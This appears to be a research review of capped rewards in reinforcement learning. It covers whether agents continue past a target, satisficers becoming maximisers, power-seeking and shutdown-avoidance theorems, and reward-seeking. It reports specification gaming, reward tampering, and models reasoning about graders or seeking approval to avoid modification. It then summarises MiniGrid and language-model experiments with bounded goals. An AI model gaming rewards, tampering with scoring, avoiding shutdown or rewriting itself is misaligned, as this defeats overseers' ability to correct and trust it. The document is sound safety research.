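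Another reply concerned how satisficers search. A satisficer takes the first good option it finds, so its choice depends more on the details of its algorithm than on the problem. Similarly, a trained policy is definite even in situations it never met in training, but the reward alone isn't enough to predict what it does there. To predict what the agent will do after the third unit, the designer needs to know about its network, its starting behaviour and its training history.

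Armstrong had earlier made a stronger claim, that satisficers want to become maximisers. If $U$ is the quantity the agent cares about, a maximiser can be expected to produce at least as much of it as a satisficer:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{maximiser}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{satisficer}].$$

If the agent's plan is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, the easiest way to reach the threshold may be to become a maximiser first and then carry out the plan.

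One reader gave an example in which the agent has to do this. A satisficer has a threshold of 9 expected paperclips. It will toss a coin. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips, and if it wins, it can accept 9 or turn them down and get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for 10, so it expects 9. The agent can therefore reach its threshold only by changing how it makes decisions.

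Critics noted that the claim depends on where the designer puts the limit. Armstrong's satisficer limits the *expected* number of paperclips, which in the gathering task would give $\min(\mathbb{E}[n], 3)$ for $n$ units. A capped reward limits the number itself before taking the expectation, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\min(n, 3)]$. Suppose a gamble offers a 30 per cent chance of ten units and a 70 per cent chance of none. Armstrong's satisficer would accept it because the expected number is three. Under the capped reward, the gamble's expected reward is only $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ points.

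Armstrong agreed that an agent with the second kind of limit would not want to change, but said that it was already a maximiser of a bounded quantity and that the dispute was about words. But the difference is substantial for someone training an agent. An agent that can reliably gather three units gains nothing by turning itself into a maximiser of units, because the maximiser would also earn 3 points. It loses nothing either, so the capped reward neither encourages nor prevents the change. Armstrong's later argument, that the agent's behaviour is undefined, therefore applies to capped rewards, while his earlier one mostly does not.

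### Reasons to expect the agent to continue

The most direct reason is habit, since a tendency to gather the first three units can carry over to the fourth through shared weights. A similar tendency appeared in Keys and Chests, another game that Langosco and colleagues tested. The agent walks through a maze collecting keys, which earn nothing themselves. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

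In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless and the detour only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the case of a fourth unit, but the agent never had surplus keys in training. The experiment therefore shows that a habit can outlast its usefulness, but not how an agent behaves after it has repeatedly had a surplus and earned nothing from it. A capped reward would give the agent that experience, but whether this weakened the habit would depend on the learning algorithm, since a surplus unit produces no update under a policy gradient with an accurate baseline.

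In CoinRun, too, the agent's behaviour continued past the point where training episodes ended. Reaching the coin ended the episode, so in training the agent never got beyond the end wall. Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and carried on to the right every time, although its value network gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Knowing which positions the value network rated highest would not have let the designer predict that the agent would keep going.

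### Retargetable agents

A more general argument for continuing is that most goals favour keeping resources and options. Turner illustrated it in 2021 with a robot choosing between a cherry, an apple and a banana. For any preferences that make it choose the cherry, swapping the values of the cherry and the apple makes it choose the apple, and swapping those of the cherry and the banana makes it choose the banana. At least twice as many preferences therefore lead to the apple or the banana as to the cherry. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if changing something like its utility function redirects its choices in this way.

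If staying active and holding resources keeps more outcomes within reach, most versions of a goal will favour doing so. A cap on utility does not remove this tendency. Turner showed that it applies to satisficers that pick at random among good-enough options, and to any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of the available plans. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend the mathematics to agents that are far from optimal, including some whose choices depend on what they have learned from their environment.

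For example, suppose the gathering agent's training episodes ended at the third unit, and it now has seven more steps. It can finish with any number of units from three to ten, which makes eight possible outcomes. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of these, the agent will probably collect more than three units (a seven in eight chance) but is unlikely to collect all ten (one in eight).

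The argument is less useful for predicting the agent's next action. If the agent waits, it can still finish with three to nine units, and if it gathers, with four to ten. Both actions leave seven outcomes open, so counting outcomes doesn't favour either. Small changes to the environment would make the counts unequal. If uncollected units were about to disappear and the agent could put down any it didn't want, gathering would keep more outcomes open. If the agent could never put a unit down and had unlimited time, waiting would keep more open.

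*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that no measure of power with this property can rank every pair of options. In many situations, knowing that an agent tends to seek power therefore doesn't help predict what it will do. The paper argues that predictions become more reliable when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, but a choice about a fourth unit offers far less power than that.

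### Goals that fit the training record

The retargetability argument is about most versions of a goal, but training doesn't pick from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a random goal from this set, and ask whether it will shut down when given the option in a new situation.

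The proof compares shutdown, which can happen only once, with states the agent can revisit. For any compatible goal under which shutting down is best, a new goal can be made by swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of the repeatable states. Avoiding shutdown is best under the new goal, because the agent can collect the higher value repeatedly. The swap changes only the values of states outside training, so the new goal still fits everything the agent did in training.

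If there are $n$ suitable repeatable states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour avoiding it. Ignoring ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 per cent when $n = 9$.

The discount factor $\gamma$ must be high enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one. If the agent can stay in a state permanently, and getting there takes $k$ steps longer than shutting down, the state counts as long as $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma) > 1$. This allows $k$ to be at most 458 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, and at most 21 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

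The result does not transfer easily to excess behaviour, because waiting is different from shutting down. An agent that waits with three units can remain in that state indefinitely, so waiting is one of the repeatable states, and the theorem gives no reason to expect gathering instead. A language model does reach a final state when it ends its response, but its text only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state and there are no repeatable states to count in the proof.

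The definition of the goal set is more useful here than the theorem, because the goal set depends on the agent's actions as well as its reward. If the agent always waited after the third unit in training, "the more units the better" is not a compatible goal, since the agent could have gathered more. If it always gathered, the goal of holding exactly three units is ruled out. If episodes ended at the third unit, both goals remain compatible. Records of what the agent did after reaching the target can therefore help a designer rule out goals, even though the reward there was always zero.

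The theorem also assumes that the agent has a goal and that training selects that goal at random from the compatible set. Brown and Young's experiment provides evidence on both assumptions. They trained 108 agents to reach particular objects, some on a single object and some on two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. Training had always rewarded a single goal object, so it had not settled how the agents should choose between two new ones.

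The choices were nonetheless consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in pairs left out of the calculation. The predictions were right in 89.73 per cent of cases. This supports the assumption that agents can behave as though they have a goal, even where the reward did not determine their behaviour.

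The agents' preferences clearly reflected their training, which counts against the assumption of random selection. Agents that learned to value a colour or shape in the first stage still valued it after the second, even if the second stage never rewarded it. When both stages rewarded the same feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

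For the gathering task, this suggests that an agent trained first with an unlimited reward and then with a capped one would be more likely to continue past three units than one trained only with the cap. This is an extrapolation from fairly simple mazes, because Brown and Young did not test capped rewards and their episodes ended when the agent reached the goal object.

The other relevant assumption is that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any situation it met in training. A twenty-step episode formally meets this condition, because step eleven is new and the agent can't return to an earlier step. But a neural network will probably process step eleven much like step ten, and so tend to do the same thing at both. The theorem allows step eleven to have any value, so it probably overstates how undetermined the agent's behaviour is. Turner made a related point about his own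 results, noting that current training methods often fail to produce power-seeking because the policies never reach the relevant situations or reason about them.

### Whether agents come to pursue reward

Turner argues that reward reinforces behaviour and need not become the agent's goal. If so, the agent's behaviour past the cap depends on the habits it has formed. Telling it about the cap should then make little difference unless those habits already include responding to such information.

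Critics object that this underestimates capable learners. At least when the actions that earn reward differ from those that complete the task, an agent that understands its situation can get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded, so training should favour agents that pursue reward. The objection is especially strong for agents that plan by predicting future rewards, which Turner has excluded from his claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question requesting proofs or experiments, cites an argument by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

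The objection is weaker when the capped reward is accurate. An agent that wants reward and an agent that wants three units both earn 3 points in every episode, so the reward does not favour either one. They differ only where the reward is wrong, for example if the counter sometimes misses a unit. The agent that wants reward may then learn to show its units to the counter, while the one that wants three units will not.

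There is some evidence that language models reason about how they will be scored. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. It defines reward-seeking as representing the grader and adjusting behaviour to what the model believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and those that seek approval to protect another objective, such as avoiding modification.

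These two kinds of model could behave very differently after reaching a cap. A model whose only objective is approval has nothing more to gain, so it will continue only if it is not confident that the grader will accept its answer. A model with another objective can use its remaining steps for that objective without losing reward. Unlike a cap, a penalty for extra steps would discourage this.

Turner argues that reward hacking does not prove him wrong, because the term covers two different things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by changing the code that calculates it. Turner says almost everything observed so far is specification gaming, which his original claim was not about. He cites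 an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards tampering with its own reward, which the model did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

He also thinks that statements about reward in a model's written reasoning are ambiguous. "To get a higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well", or a phrase the model picked up from texts about AI. This caution is reasonable for the OpenAI checkpoints, but a model that works out what its grader will reward may behave like a reward-seeker whatever its motives.

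Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training. He had argued that an agent would form its goals before it knew what reward was, as children do. But language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking from the start.

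Some researchers expect powerful systems to pursue reward, others expect them to follow a collection of context-dependent habits, and others expect them to pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that this dispute is hard to settle because all three can produce behaviour that scores highly in training. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the model, treats a motivation as a tendency to favour actions expected to lead to some result. This is meant only as a way to predict behaviour, and doesn't imply that the network contains anything resembling a motive.

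Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the case for expecting reward-seeking in particular: it is a simple goal, and an agent that has it needs no extra reasoning to connect its goal with high reward. But the same is true of several closely related goals. In the gathering task, an agent might want the reward, a count of three on the designer's screen, or the designer's record of a successful episode. These goals are equivalent in training, but if the screen froze at two, an agent that wanted it to show three would keep gathering.

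### Desires that training leaves unsettled

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes considers an agent with two learning processes. One improves its picture of the world, and the other adjusts its desires to match the reward it receives. If the second process runs for too long, the agent's desires come to match the reward's mistakes too, which leads to specification gaming. If it stops too early or misses some situations, the agent's desires remain poorly defined in the situations it hasn't covered. Byrnes regards goal misgeneralisation as a failure of this second kind.

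Unlike an agent trained by policy gradients with an accurate baseline, this sort of agent can learn from a reward that is lower than it predicted. Suppose its experience with the first three units leads it to predict 0.8 points for a fourth. Each time it gathers a fourth unit and receives nothing, its prediction falls. As long as the agent sometimes gathers a fourth unit during training, the cap gradually removes its preference for doing so. But as in Q-learning, gathering then only ties with waiting, so the agent ends up indifferent to excess units rather than averse to them.

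If episodes end at the third unit, the correction never happens, and the agent still wants a fourth when training ends. Byrnes warns that in such cases the result can depend on the order in which the agent acquired its desires, and perhaps even on the random seed. Brown and Young found that order mattered in a similar way for their much simpler agents.

Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with what happens when the agent's concepts no longer fit the world. A desire refers to things as the agent understands them, and a new environment may present them in a form that training never covered. If units start to arrive in boxes of ten, an agent with a perfectly reliable count rule could take three units from an open box, or three whole boxes containing thirty units. Both would be natural extensions of "stop at three".

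## Experiments with agents given bounded goals

A direct test of excess behaviour would involve training an agent on a capped reward, giving it spare time after it met the target with no other reward to earn, and counting what it did in that time. Three sets of experiments with bounded goals come close, but none meets all of these conditions. Metoyer trained agents to satisfy a set of needs while also rewarding them for finishing a task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked language models to keep a quantity near a target and penalised them for overshooting it. Pihlakas (2025), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, trained agents in small grid worlds where they lost points for both hunger and overeating.

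| Experiment | How the agent met the reward | What excess earned | Other reward available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metoyer | Training | Nothing while a need was at zero, but needs returned in most runs | Up to 1 point for finishing the task |
| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | Text in the conversation, with no training | A penalty outside a band around the target | 1 point for each unit consumed |
| Pihlakas | Training, except for one language model | A penalty above a threshold | Points for eating |

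### Three needs and a task

Metoyer used two puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and picks up a ball. It sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid in front of it. Finishing the task ends the episode and pays

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps taken and $T$ is the time limit, 640 steps in DoorKey and 270 in KeyCorridor.

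The agent's three needs supplied a second reward. Each new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1, while picking something up or opening the door reduced the corresponding need to zero. This satiation reward could never total more than 0.75 points. In most runs, every need also grew by a fixed amount at each step. At a growth rate of 1/160, a need that had fallen to zero would take 160 steps to reach its maximum of 1.

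Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for two million steps per run. Each condition usually had 20 runs, which differed only in their random seeds. A run counted as solved if the agent finished the task in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training.

Adding only the satiation reward to the task reward helped. In DoorKey, agents with just the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that also had needs growing at 1/160 solved it in all 20. The benefit seems to have come from the one-off rewards for useful steps such as picking up the key. When Metoyer stopped the needs from growing back, agents first solved the task after about 283,000 steps, slightly sooner than the 312,000 at a growth rate of 1/160.

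### An action that resets the needs

MiniGrid gives the agent a seventh action, "done", which has no effect in either puzzle. In some runs, Metoyer changed it to set all three needs to zero. Taking it at the start of an episode then earned the agent 0.75 points, the most it could ever earn from its needs. Taking it again earned only as much as the needs had grown back since.

The reset almost completely prevented the agents from learning the task.

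| Task | Growth per step | Advantage normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the reset were active. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and their episodes usually ran almost to the time limit. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on 200 layouts, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the satiation cap.

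The agents with the reset did this with policies close to random. An agent choosing equally among the seven actions would have an entropy of $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. Their median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94, depending on the setting, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 for the matching agents without the reset. They pressed the reset on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew four times as fast. A random agent would press it on about 14 per cent.

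An agent that pressed the reset at every step would keep its needs at zero and collect the full 0.75 points. The trained agents already collected about 0.7, so constant pressing would have added at most about 0.06. The satiation reward was therefore nearly the same whichever action they took, much as a capped reward is the same for gathering and waiting after the third unit. Training also included a small entropy bonus, which could partly explain the near-uniform policies. Metoyer didn't vary the bonus, but calls it the most important training setting left untested.

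### Why solving was still the better policy

The task reward should have broken the tie. An agent that doesn't finish the task can earn at most 0.75 points in an episode, all from the needs. If it finishes, it can earn the task reward as well, because pressing the reset takes only one step.

Suppose an agent in DoorKey presses the reset and then reaches the goal at step 17, the median length of the shortest solutions. The task reward is $1 - 0.9 \times 17/640 \approx 0.98$, which a discount factor of 0.99 reduces to about 0.83. With the 0.75 from the reset, the total is about 1.58, minus a small amount for needs that grow on the way. An agent that never solved the task would get less than half as much, however many times it pressed the reset.

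Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each puzzle by finding the shortest solution and calculating its return in the real environment. At the growth rates used with the reset, the best solution he tried on each layout included one or two presses and earned at least 1.46 points. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

The comparison was closer in DoorKey without the reset when needs grew very fast. At a rate of 1/20, the shortest solution earned at most 0.75 points on 35 of the 200 layouts, because needs rose so much during the walk to the goal. If the agent dropped the key and picked it up again once along the way, it earned at least 0.97 points on every layout. Solving the task was therefore still best, although the best solution sometimes included picking up the key again.

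These calculations show that PPO failed to learn the behaviour the reward favoured. However, they assume that the agent knows the whole layout, and Metoyer's agents saw only part of the grid, so they don't establish the best policy for those agents. Metoyer also made the calculations after the experiments, so they were not among the predictions he recorded in advance.

### Why PPO did not learn the task

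Metoyer suggests that the reset made satisfaction too easy. An untrained agent presses "done" about 91 times in a 640-step episode by chance. These presses keep its needs low and probably give it most of the capped reward before it has learned anything. It rarely reaches the goal, and many small rewards for relieving its needs surround each large reward for the task. PPO rescales the advantages in each batch, so the small rewards also affect how much weight the rare success gets.

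The training logs fit this account. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, usually within the first few per cent of training. It still failed to learn the task in 77 of those 79 runs, and its success rate rose noticeably before falling again in only 7 of the 77. Most of these agents therefore found the goal by accident and never learned to return to it, so they had no skill for the reset to displace.

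Metoyer presents the explanation as an untested hypothesis. The part about rescaling is especially hard to check, because agents with only the task reward solved 0 of 20 DoorKey runs without rescaling. If a run fails with the reset and without rescaling, either the reset or the lack of rescaling could be the cause.

Metoyer's agents had a different problem from excess behaviour. They satisfied one reward so easily that they never learned to earn the other, whereas the gathering agent has learned its task and may carry on afterwards. The experiment is still a useful warning for anyone writing a capped reward, because an untrained agent that can nearly reach the cap by chance has little left to learn from the reward.

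### Charging for each reset

In DoorKey, with needs growing at 1/160 and normalisation on, Metoyer then subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each press.

| Price per press | Solved | Median presses per 100 steps | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0 | 22 steps |

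Metoyer had expected agents to solve only 3 of 20 runs at a penalty of 0.1 per press, but they solved all 20. For a smaller grid that required no exploration, he calculated that the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, that policy presses once at the start and walks to the goal, whereas the PPO agents pressed about 27 times per episode and usually failed.

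The penalty for random pressing may explain why the results changed so sharply between 0.01 and 0.1 points per press. After discounting, an untrained agent's presses in an episode add up to about 14 times the penalty for a single press. At 0.01 the agent loses 0.14 points, well below the 0.75 points available from the needs. At 0.1 it loses 1.4 points, more than the needs can provide, so it has an immediate reason to press less. Metoyer tested no penalties in between, so the exact threshold is unknown.

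When pressing the reset carried a penalty of 0.1, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still pressed it at least once per episode, although they reliably finished the task. They also learned more slowly than agents without a reset. Averaged over all of training, the success rate was 60 per cent with this penalty, compared with 82 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 90 per cent with no reset.

The price is a penalty on the unwanted action, so these results are evidence about penalties rather than capped rewards.

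### Repeated pick-ups

Even without the reset, the DoorKey agents could also exploit their needs by picking up the key, dropping it, waiting for the need to grow back and picking it up again. Metoyer calls this *farming* and generally counted it when an agent that hadn't solved the task made more than five rewarded repeats per episode.

Agents farmed more often when their needs returned faster. The third column of the table shows the relief an agent gets from picking up the key ten steps after the previous pickup. This relief is the square of the need that has regrown by then.

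| Growth per step | Runs with farming, normalisation on | Relief after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 | 0.0002 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 | 0.004 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 | 0.03 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 | 0.06 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 | 0.11 |

Metoyer tested a more careful version of the idea that agents repeat an action when repeating it brings enough reward, using a formula for the value of the loop that combined the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the satiation reward. The formula predicted poorly. Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 should have cut farming to at most 2 of 10 runs, but it stayed at 7 of 10. Enlarging the reward at a slower growth rate should have produced farming in 2 to 8 of 10 runs, but it produced none.

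Advantage normalisation made a much clearer difference. At a growth rate of 1/40, across three sizes of satiation reward, agents farmed in 27 of 60 runs with normalisation and 0 of 60 without it. Metoyer had not predicted this, so he registered a prediction and repeated the comparison with new seeds. This time agents farmed in 9 of 20 runs with normalisation and in none without it. The result fits the earlier point that rescaling can turn small differences in reward into large policy updates.

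A designer could not simply switch normalisation off, because DoorKey agents given only the task reward learned nothing without it. Doing so also wouldn't prevent every kind of repetition, since the agents described earlier that collected a fixed bonus over and over were trained without normalisation.

Farming was a bad policy even by the agent's own reward. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, the farming agents spent about half or more of their actions picking up and dropping. This kept one need low and earned some reward at each pick-up, but the agent lost more as the other two needs rose almost to their maximum of 1. The drive therefore rose from 0.75 to about 2, and the total satiation reward was between −1.54 and −1.27 points per episode.

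In KeyCorridor, farming appeared only early in training. The typical agent peaked at 8 to 28 pick-ups per episode, depending on the growth rate, but made fewer than two by the end, and agents solved the task in every run. A repetitive habit can therefore fade when an agent learns something better to do. Metoyer did not establish why the DoorKey agents kept farming. He had suspected that they began before they first found the goal and then got stuck, but agents that started some early episodes in the goal room farmed in 10 of 20 runs, about as often as the others.

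Most of these repeated pick-ups met a need that had partly returned, so they were not excess behaviour. The same is true when an agent gathers a replacement for a unit it has used up.

### Runs in which the needs did not return

Two of Metoyer's comparison conditions, both with capped rewards, come closer to the gathering task. In one, the needs never grew, so the agent could relieve each need only once, and picking up the key a second time earned nothing. In the other, the agent received a fixed reward for each kind of event, at most once per episode.

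When their needs never grew, these agents typically took 19.7 steps to solve an episode. The median shortest solution was 17 steps, so they had little time for surplus pick-ups. In the third round of experiments, agents given a one-off reward solved all 20 runs. They may still have made a few useless pick-ups, because under Metoyer's categories a successful agent is a solver however often it repeats an action.

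The task reward probably explains why these agents moved on. An agent holding the key could earn almost a full point by walking to the goal, and each step of delay reduced the reward by about a hundredth of a point. They were in the same position as the gathering agent that can sweep the floor for a point after its third unit. Reaching the goal also ended the episode, so the agents never had time left after earning all the available reward.

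Agents that had no such direction behaved differently. PPO never learned DoorKey with only the task reward and no normalisation, and its agents picked up objects a median of 5.7 times per episode, although they earned nothing for doing so. Near-random behaviour over hundreds of steps is enough to produce this many pick-ups. An agent that keeps picking things up after it has satisfied a need therefore doesn't necessarily want more of them.

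### How reliable these results are

Metoyer's single-author preprint covers two small puzzles and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. He registered his predictions before each round of experiments, and from the third round on he recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing them. Readers can confirm that the published file matches the fingerprint, but they cannot independently verify when he created the fingerprint.

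Metoyer groups his predictions into 23 hypotheses, of which 14 were supported and 9 were not. Most of the unsupported ones were about causes, such as why agents farm or whether returning needs speed up learning. The main effect of the reset was supported, and in KeyCorridor it was larger than he expected. He predicted that agents would solve 6 of 20 runs there, and they solved none. A difference of 20 runs to 0 is very unlikely to be luck, even if the registration dates were wrong.

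The program that detected events also had a flaw. During training, it missed all door openings in the first episode of each of the 16 parallel environments, and it never rewarded a pick-up or door opening on the last step of an episode. Metoyer cannot tell how much this changed the learning. The flaw doesn't affect the limit of 0.75 points, which holds for any sequence of events. Overall, there is good evidence that the reset prevented learning in these puzzles, but the explanations for this are weak.

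### Language models asked to hold a level

In a study first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested language models that had not been trained on the reward. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each through every 100-step simulation. At each step, the model received the current state, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with how much to consume.

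In the simplest task with a bounded target, the model kept one internal level near that target while random changes pushed it up and down. The changes lowered the level slightly on average, so the model had to keep consuming a little. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model received a penalty of ten times that distance.

Unlike a capped reward, this one penalizes the model for going too far above the target. Suppose the level is 8 above the target and the model consumes 5 more units. The units earn 5 points, but a level of 13 above the target brings a penalty of 130, and the penalty continues at every step until the level comes back down. The model can't lower the level itself, so it has to wait.

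Both models largely succeeded at this task, and their rare failures did not escalate. When they had to maintain two independent levels at once, both models drove one level far above its target in some trials. The table shows three trials of GPT-4o mini, which overshot on the second level in all three.

| Trial | Overshoot began | What the model consumed | Final distance above target |
|---|---|---|---|
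| 2 | Step 67 | 5 units at most steps | 131 |
| 4 | Step 42 | Up to 10 units at a time | 227 |
| 6 | Step 8 | 5 more units almost every time from step 31, reaching 325 | 10,978 |

By step 99 of the sixth trial, the model was earning 325 points for the units it consumed and losing almost 110,000 to the penalty. The second trial was less clear because the level was already well above the target before step 67. The model had paused consumption to let the level fall, then resumed.

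Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the overshooting as systematic but do not give failure rates. They note that models succeeded throughout some trials and behaved sensibly for tens of steps in many others. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that models usually did not recover once they started to overshoot. They prefer to examine individual runs because averages hide the pattern. One trial may fail at step 8 and another at step 67, and the model may overshoot on either level.

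In a related task, two totals had no upper limit but gave smaller returns as they grew. The model could add up to ten units per step, and it lost points if the totals drifted apart. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided the units between the totals, then put all ten into the first total at every step from 11 to 100. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. By then, another unit would have earned about seven times as much in the second total, even without the penalty for imbalance. A hint in the prompt that balance was beneficial improved performance but did not prevent every failure.

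### Why the language models overshot

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations but test none of them. The models may copy their own recent actions instead of responding to the current state. They may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain. Their training may have added several goals together, which can reward pursuing one goal and neglecting another. A long, repetitive task may also gradually disturb the models' internal state.

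Copying fits the examples best. In the sixth trial, the model's consumption kept rising in steps of five, from 15 to 20 to 25 and beyond, as if it were continuing a number pattern. In another trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku used only the numbers 0 and 7 for a while. Copying also explains why a model could behave well at first and fail later, once it had produced a pattern to continue.

The other explanations fit less well. If the models generally fell back on maximising, they should also have overshot when there was only one level, unless the second level made them uncertain. Maximising the sum of the rewards doesn't explain the overshooting either, because the penalty in the sixth trial was hundreds of times larger than the reward for consumption, so an agent doing that would have stopped.

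These trials are poor evidence about what a capped reward teaches, because the models had not been trained on this reward and it gave them a strong reason to stop. But the trials do show that a language model can respect a limit for dozens of steps and then abandon it, even when exceeding it is penalised. The same could happen to a model trained with a capped reward, which carries no penalty for going further. The two models are old and small by current standards, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not test newer ones.

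### Food and drink in grid worlds

Pihlakas built a set of grid worlds around similar ideas, in which agents look for food. In the simplest version, eating always earns points. In the homeostatic version, the agent also loses points when its food level falls below one threshold or rises above another. Other versions add drink, or coins that the agent can collect without limit.

He trained agents with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, for about a million steps each. DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. He also ran GPT-4o mini in a single trial, where it learned only from its message history. The table gives average scores on layouts not used in training. For each algorithm, it shows the best of three network designs.

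| Agent | Eating always earns points | Too little and too much both cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini matched the handwritten rules when more food was always better. When the food level had to stay within a range, none of the trained agents did noticeably better than random actions. DQN did somewhat better when it was trained and tested on the same layout, but its best score, −72.91, was still far below that of the handwritten rules.

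The published scores combine the penalties for eating too little and too much, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent couldn't stop eating. GPT-4o mini scored exactly −92.75 on changing layouts, and two versions of A2C got the same average on a fixed layout. In the version with both food and drink, GPT-4o mini and all three versions of A2C scored −185.50, exactly twice as much. These agents probably failed by not eating at all, since that would give the same score on every layout. Overeating should give scores that vary with the layout, because the agent has to reach the food first.

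## Ways to make the agent stop

A cap does not prevent the gathering agent from continuing after its third unit, so a designer who wants it to stop has to add something. The smallest additions change when an episode ends or the penalty for an action. Larger ones change the situations the agent trains in, the rule it uses to choose actions, or what people offer it after training.

### Ending the episode at the target

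The designer can end each training episode as soon as the agent picks up its third unit. The reward still reinforces collecting the first three units, and there are no later actions for it to reinforce by accident.

The policy still assigns a probability to gathering when the agent has three units, though, and the agent will act on it if someone runs it without the cut-off. In the shared-weights example, learning to gather the first three units left the agent 95 per cent likely to gather a fourth. Ending the training episodes earlier doesn't change that figure. If the same tendency holds at higher counts, an agent with seven steps left will gather 6.7 more units on average. The cut-off also prevents a KL penalty from restraining the agent once it has three units, because training no longer includes those situations.

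The method is much safer if the cut-off stays in place after training, because the environment then stops the agent whatever it has learned. In *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024), the agent becomes inactive at the end of an episode until someone gives it a new task. This works as long as the cut-off detects the target correctly. If the counter misses a unit, the agent keeps running in a situation it never met in training.

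Ending the episode at the target can also give the agent a reason to delay reaching it. Suppose the agent can also sweep the floor for one point per step. An agent that gathers three units straight away ends the episode with 3 points. If it gathers two, sweeps for seven steps and gathers the third on the last step, it earns 10.

Another option is to give the agent a "stop" action that ends the episode. Once it has three units, an agent that chooses at random between gathering, waiting and stopping gathers about 0.9 more units in seven steps, compared with 3.5 if it can only gather or wait. But stopping at zero, one or two units forfeits points, so training makes the agent rarely stop at those counts. Shared weights may make it rarely stop at three units as well. A capped reward doesn't correct this, because at three units all three actions lead to the same total reward.

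### A small cost per unit

A cost breaks the tie. If each unit costs the agent $c$ points to gather, its return for $n$ units is

$$\min(n, 3) - cn.$$

With a cost of $c$ per unit, each of the first three units adds $1 - c$, and each later one subtracts $c$. Stopping at three is therefore strictly best for any cost between 0 and 1. At a cost of exactly 1, the first three units add nothing, and above 1 the agent does best to gather none.

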